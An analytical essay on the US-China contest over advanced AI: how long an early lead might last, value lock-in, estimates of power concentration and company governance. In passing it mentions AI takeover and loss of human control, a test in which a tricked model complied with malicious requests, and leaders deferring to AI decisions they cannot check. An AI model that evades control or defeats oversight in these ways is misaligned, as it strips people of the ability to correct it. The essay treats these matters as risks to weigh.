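Industrial technology helped to improve itself, since steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal. Yet Britain's lead faded after about a century. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing peaked at about 23 percent around 1880 and fell below 14 percent by 1913, when the United States had 32 percent. Britain had tried to protect its lead by restricting the emigration of skilled workers until 1824 and the export of many machines until 1843.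 Samuel Slater got round the rules in 1789 by memorising the design of British spinning machines and sailing to America.

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology throughout their economies, even if others invent more of it. Germany led in chemistry before the First World War, but the United States trained many more ordinary mechanical engineers and used new machines in more industries. Japan dominated parts of the electronics industry in the 1980s without overtaking the United States, which adopted computers more widely.

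If Ding is right, having the best model a few months early means little unless the leader's companies also use AI well. That fits China's emphasis on adoption, though Ding thinks China is worse at spreading new technology than its strength in research would suggest. But the historical cases took decades, and a software takeoff could be over before differences in adoption had much effect.

Some technological differences have lasted far longer. *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 B.C.?* (2010), by Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong, compares the technologies that the predecessors of today's countries used in 1000 BC, AD 0 and 1500. Places with more advanced technology in 1500 tend to be richer today. The researchers think this is most likely because people who already use many technologies find it cheaper to adopt the next one.

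Persistence over centuries is better evidence about countries far behind than about close rivals. China was among the most advanced places in 1500 but had fallen far behind Britain by 1900, so being near the front didn't secure its position. In AI, such persistence suggests that countries without chips or skilled researchers could stay far behind both the United States and China. It gives little reason to expect that whichever of the two develops advanced AI six months earlier will stay ahead.

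### Why an early lead is more likely to last

Forethought expects an early takeoff to be faster because it would depend mostly on software. A follower that started six months late would miss half of a one-year takeoff, but only a twentieth of a ten-year one. A slower takeoff would also leave more time for spies, departing employees and published research to spread the leader's methods.

MacAskill's estimates follow this pattern. He gives a 90 percent chance that some country gains a decisive advantage if advanced AI arrives in 2027, and 60 percent if it arrives in 2045. The first figure looks high, because in 2027 a lab with AI years ahead of its rivals would still depend on human workers and ordinary construction times. Its rivals could catch up in software in the meantime.

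By 2045, robots might put new designs into production almost immediately. A lead in factories would also be harder to steal than one in software, since a spy can copy a model but not a chip plant. A late takeoff would give followers more time to catch up, but any lead that survived could therefore last longer.

An early lead seems more likely to last than a later one, provided the leader can prevent theft. Software progress alone could put the leader years ahead, and AI that advanced might find faster ways to build things or to defend against an attack. But theft would hurt an early leader the most, because in 2027 almost all of its advantage over other countries would be in its models and chips, and a thief could copy the models in a day.

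## Would a different leader make a different long-run future?

If one country or company gains a decisive advantage and keeps control of its AI, which one it is could matter for a very long time. In that case, the future would probably be better under American than Chinese leadership, mainly because a Chinese lead seems more likely to leave power with a handful of people. But an American lead also carries that danger, especially if advanced AI arrives as early as 2027.

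### How a leader could lock in its values

Lock-in happens when some values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it as a fall in uncertainty about the long-run future, where many outcomes were possible before a given moment and far fewer are likely afterwards. Society can keep changing after lock-in. If the United States rather than China came to dominate the world, its government might later change many times, but its victory could still have ruled out many possible futures.

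William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a dominant power could preserve a constitution. The government would train an AI to understand and enforce the text, make all police and military robots obey it, and store copies of the AI in many places. As the AI learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that newer versions had kept its goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself.

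A leader could also shape the future through the values it trains into AI. Most future minds may be artificial, and whoever makes them will choose their values. A dictator could create a population of AIs that sincerely supports the regime and needs no surveillance. A well-meaning democracy could make the mistake of giving every new generation the moral views of the present one. Individual leaders might also live indefinitely or train AI to imitate them, which would remove the succession problems that have ended many regimes.

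Military dominance would protect a leader from foreign rivals, but lock-in doesn't require it. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, each country could keep whatever it held at that time. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space. If whoever reaches a star system first can hold it, the balance of power at the start of space settlement could last indefinitely.

A government could secure permanent power in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders who are very likely to stay in power for ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power keeps falling from one period to the next. If a government has a 10 percent chance of falling in each period, it has a 35 percent chance of lasting about 10,000 years and a 12 percent chance of lasting about ten million. If the risk starts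 at 10 percent and halves with every period, the government has an 81 percent chance of never falling.

Regimes and values have always changed, which is a reason to doubt that any could be locked in. MacAskill replies that much of this change came from death, new technology and foreign competition, all of which advanced AI could reduce. His personal judgement is that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through something other than human extinction or an AI takeover. His argument makes lock-in plausible, but it depends on people being able to build AI that keeps to its goals while it learns, which nobody has shown to be possible.

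### The case for a democratic lead

Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the country that builds the most capable AI will shape the rules for using it. Its best argument is that AI could remove a limit on repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse. AI could do the work without them. China has already used facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance in Xinjiang, and it exports such technology to other authoritarian governments.

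Anthropic also expects governments to deploy new military capabilities within weeks. Graylin doubts that the United States could move that fast, because certifying a model for national security work can take more than 12 months. He cites reports that American forces planned operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model. He thinks Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. If he is right, the United States could lead by six to nine months and still deploy worse models than China.

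Both Anthropic and Graylin say the competition has no finish line, but Graylin concludes that Washington exaggerates the importance of being first. The premise supports his conclusion better than Anthropic's. If the contest never ends, a Chinese lead in 2028 could do great harm, but other countries could still overtake China. Anthropic's case is much stronger if a leader could entrench itself before others caught up.

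### Could a Chinese lead be no worse?

Some people who fear an AI takeover think a Chinese lead might be no worse than an American one, or even safer. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, so it has a strong reason to stop any AI it can't control. It also seems willing to put other goals ahead of faster AI. For example, it has restricted purchases of American chips and publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI.

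The same political system could hide a dangerous fault in an AI, because officials who report bad news risk their careers and an engineer who warned the public would probably be punished. The party's caution might prevent one permanent disaster by keeping its AI under control, but it might also make another more likely, because the party could then use the AI to stay in power indefinitely.

Taylor suggested another argument in China's favour to MacAskill. AI might become so persuasive that false ideologies spread through open societies faster than people could examine them. A state that controlled information might then protect its citizens' judgement better. But it would also decide which ideas they could hear, and MacAskill thinks the best ideas are more likely to win in an open society.

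### How safe is power in American hands?

The outcome Anthropic fears in China could also happen in the United States. A president or company head whose AI obeyed nobody else would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials or employees. Taylor estimates a 22 percent chance of extreme concentration of power if advanced AI arrives in 2027 and the United States gains a decisive advantage. Forethought defines this concentration as fewer than 20 people controlling almost all of the world's resources. Taylor lowers the estimate to 10 percent for arrival in 2035 and 7 percent for 2045, because a slower takeoff gives institutions more time to prepare.

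American institutions still seem safer than Chinese ones. The United States has elections, independent courts and several competing AI companies. The Chinese Communist Party's highest body, the Politburo Standing Committee, consists of seven men. Taylor and MacAskill both put the chance of extreme concentration of power under a dominant China at about 50 percent.

MacAskill suggests the US Constitution might be an early success at lock-in. Its liberal values have survived in some form for over 250 years, and they could last far longer if the United States wrote them into AI-enforced institutions. But the Constitution of 1787 also protected slavery. An AI that enforced the framers' intentions exactly might have kept slavery in place, so even a democracy that leads in AI could do harm by locking in its rules too early.

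### Forethought's estimate of the value of the future

Taylor and MacAskill tried to calculate how the value of the future depends on when AI research becomes fully automated. They assumed that AI doesn't take over and that nearly all of the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible one. The value is then the chance of reaching such a future:

V = P(power stays dispersed) × P(no other catastrophe) × P(good-enough values) × P(good reflection)

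Each probability assumes the earlier steps have gone well. People have good-enough values if enough reflection would lead them to the best ones. Good reflection means that they don't fix their views too early and that groups with different values can reach bargains that benefit them all.

| Chance, in percent | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
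|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power stays dispersed | 76 | 80 | 75 | 80.1 | 86.5 | 80.1 |
| No other catastrophe | 97 | 96 | 95 | 98.5 | 97 | 95.5 |
| Good-enough values | 57 | 65 | 55 | 16 | 19.5 | 13.7 |
| Good reflection | 50 | 55 | 40 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 40.1 |
| **Published value, V** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Taylor's figures for 2027 multiply to 0.21 (0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50). Those for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the published 0.14, but 2045 is still the worst of the three dates and 2035 the best.

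MacAskill's results are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he thinks few leaders would have good enough values. He gives some weight to the idea that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce, have good enough values. On that view, even if America led, the future would usually fall far short of the best one.

Taylor's figures also show where the danger of extreme concentration comes from. Multiplying each country's chance of a decisive advantage by the risk under its leadership gives:

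| Risk of extreme concentration, in percentage points | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the US gains a decisive advantage | 18.7 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| After China gains one | 5 | 15 | 25 |

If advanced AI arrives in 2027, nearly four fifths of the risk comes from the United States, simply because it is so likely to be ahead. If it arrives in 2045, about nine tenths comes from China. People worried about an early arrival therefore have more reason to work on preventing an American coup, while the contest between the countries matters more if AI arrives late.

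### How much of the estimate depends on the leader?

Taylor and MacAskill at first expected later arrivals to lead to better futures, because society would have more time to prepare. They changed their minds partly because China is more likely to gain a decisive advantage if AI arrives later. Their estimate of a 50 percent risk under China is therefore important, but they give little evidence for it.

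Suppose that power is no likelier to concentrate under China than under the United States. Taylor's results then become:

| Assumption | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's published inputs | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Same concentration risk under either country | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| The same, with 2035's values and reflection in 2045 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Changing the concentration risk alone doesn't change the order of the dates, partly because Taylor also expects worse values under Chinese leadership, which lowers the later figures for 2045. If values and reflection were as good in 2045 as in 2035, the two dates would be about equally good. But China doesn't account for all of that difference, since Taylor's reasons for late dates also seem to include AI gradually corrupting people's values.

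MacAskill's ranking of the dates does change. His figures imply an American concentration risk of about 21 percent in 2027, 10 percent in 2035 and 16 percent in 2045. Applying the same risks to China gives values of 0.044, 0.073 and 0.047, so 2045 becomes slightly better than 2027. For both forecasters, 2035 remains clearly better than 2027 whatever they assume about China, because China has little chance of leading in 2027.

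The leader has a larger effect in a direct comparison of the two countries. On Taylor's figures for 2035, power stays dispersed 90 percent of the time if the United States gains a decisive advantage and 50 percent of the time if China does. All else equal, the future on these figures would be 1.8 times as valuable under American leadership as under Chinese leadership.

### If nobody can control the AI

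These estimates all leave out the danger that humans lose control of AI, in which case it hardly matters which country built it. The choice of leader still matters to anyone who thinks humans have a reasonable chance of keeping control, but it may justify only a small increase in the risk of losing it. Suppose a slowdown would lower the American chance of leading from 80 to 70 percent, and whoever leads gains a decisive advantage. On Taylor's figures for 2035, the chance that power stays dispersed would fall from 82 to 78 percent. The slowdown would still be worthwhile if it raised the chance of keeping AI under control from 60 percent to just over 63. If good-enough values were also half as likely under China as under the United States, the slowdown would have to raise that chance to about 66 percent.

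The AI Futures Project's illustrative figures imply that careful regulation would bring a much larger gain, from 25 to 60 percent. So someone can strongly prefer an American lead and still want to give up part of it for safety.

The leader might also affect whether anyone keeps control of advanced AI. Anthropic cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when tricked with a common technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is evidence that DeepSeek took fewer precautions against misuse, but it doesn't show whether a more advanced Chinese AI would disobey its makers.

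MacAskill disagrees with people who fear an AI takeover but think nobody can predict whether an American or a Chinese future would be better. An AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation, and calling that a disaster means judging that civilisation to be worse than a human one. If people can judge that, he sees no strong reason why they couldn't also compare two human futures. Human futures may be more alike than human and AI ones, but he thinks they could still differ greatly in value.

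### Does it matter which company leads?

The differences between companies matter most if advanced AI arrives early, before governments have much control over it. Anthropic's structure would leave a small group in charge. Public shareholders can never have more than 49.9 percent of the votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The seven co-founders control the other 50.1 percent through a single share. Each has promised to give away 80 percent of their stake in the company, but that wouldn't reduce their voting power.

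A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's board. In October 2026 it had four members, including former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers it sensible for running a company but not focused on AI safety.

There are 11 founders and trustees in total, so if Anthropic gained a decisive advantage and answered to nobody else, the result would meet Forethought's definition of extreme concentration of power. Most of the founders would at least have to agree, because otherwise their share follows the public vote. Meta offers less protection, because Mark Zuckerberg alone has long held a majority of its votes. A 2025 reorganisation gave a nonprofit foundation the right to appoint OpenAI's board.

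These rules protect the public only while courts can enforce them. A company with a decisive advantage could ignore its own charter, or a government might seize its AI first. In either case, the character of the people in charge and whom the AI obeys would matter more than the company's share structure.

Which Chinese company leads probably matters less. Graylin describes Chinese labs as fierce competitors, but he accepts that the state can direct them when it thinks critical national interests are at stake.

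### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, company heads argued publicly about how much authority people should give to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their argument resembles the one for self-driving cars, that once AI is better than people at preventing deaths, more people will die if we insist on human control.

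Amodei, the company's chief executive, had said similar things about particular tasks. In February he said people would want to hand safety-critical cases to AI. In a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps according to values derived from human ones. But he had also said people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei's rivals presented themselves as defenders of human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, opposed a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called the idea terrible. Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished between AI governing society, which he rejects, and AI completing a task such as designing a drug. He accused his rivals of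 using slogans about human control without changing what they build. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

The Straits Times notes in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report. Even so, the dispute is weak evidence that the companies would govern differently. Castro notes that Altman's stated position is close to Amodei's. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, told Axios that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, whether or not they welcome it. Ball writes in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that his team's central question is how to restructure free society so that people keep their rights and agency.

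Amodei's distinction may also be hard to maintain. If a minister approves every recommendation from an AI because nobody can check its reasoning, the minister still has formal authority but the AI makes the decisions. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. That could happen whichever of these companies leads, without anyone choosing it.

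The values that leaders train into their models could create a more lasting difference between them. Anthropic, for example, says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September, and if models increasingly design their successors, a company's early choices about values could affect many later generations of models. For now, people decide what each new model should value, so a company can correct its mistakes.

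### Why different leaders may act alike

Competition pushes companies towards the same behaviour whatever their founders believe. Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned about safety, but it says in its share filing that it will not slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. OpenAI or Google would face the same pressure in its place.

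Countries copy each other too. Amodei has argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries use them first. Such weapons would also remove one of the main obstacles to a coup at home, which is that soldiers can refuse orders. A democracy that built them to keep up with China would therefore become more vulnerable to the authoritarian rule it was trying to prevent.

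The struggle for power may also favour similar people everywhere. MacAskill thinks those most likely to become global dictators are also more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or cruel. If so, a dictator from an American company might be no kinder than one from the Communist Party. The advantage of an American lead would then be that it made a dictatorship less likely.

Competition would have much less influence on a leader that nobody could catch. A company that releases models quickly because it fears losing customers could be more careful once it had no serious rivals, and a government could stop building weapons. Either could also stop listening to critics. How companies and governments behave in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what they would do with a decisive advantage.

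If no country gained such an advantage, the United States and China might remain separate powers and lock in different values at home. MacAskill thinks they could also agree on a treaty and build AI to enforce it, provided each could verify that the other's police and military systems would comply. The leading country at the time would then influence how much of the future each country controlled, but it wouldn't determine all of it.
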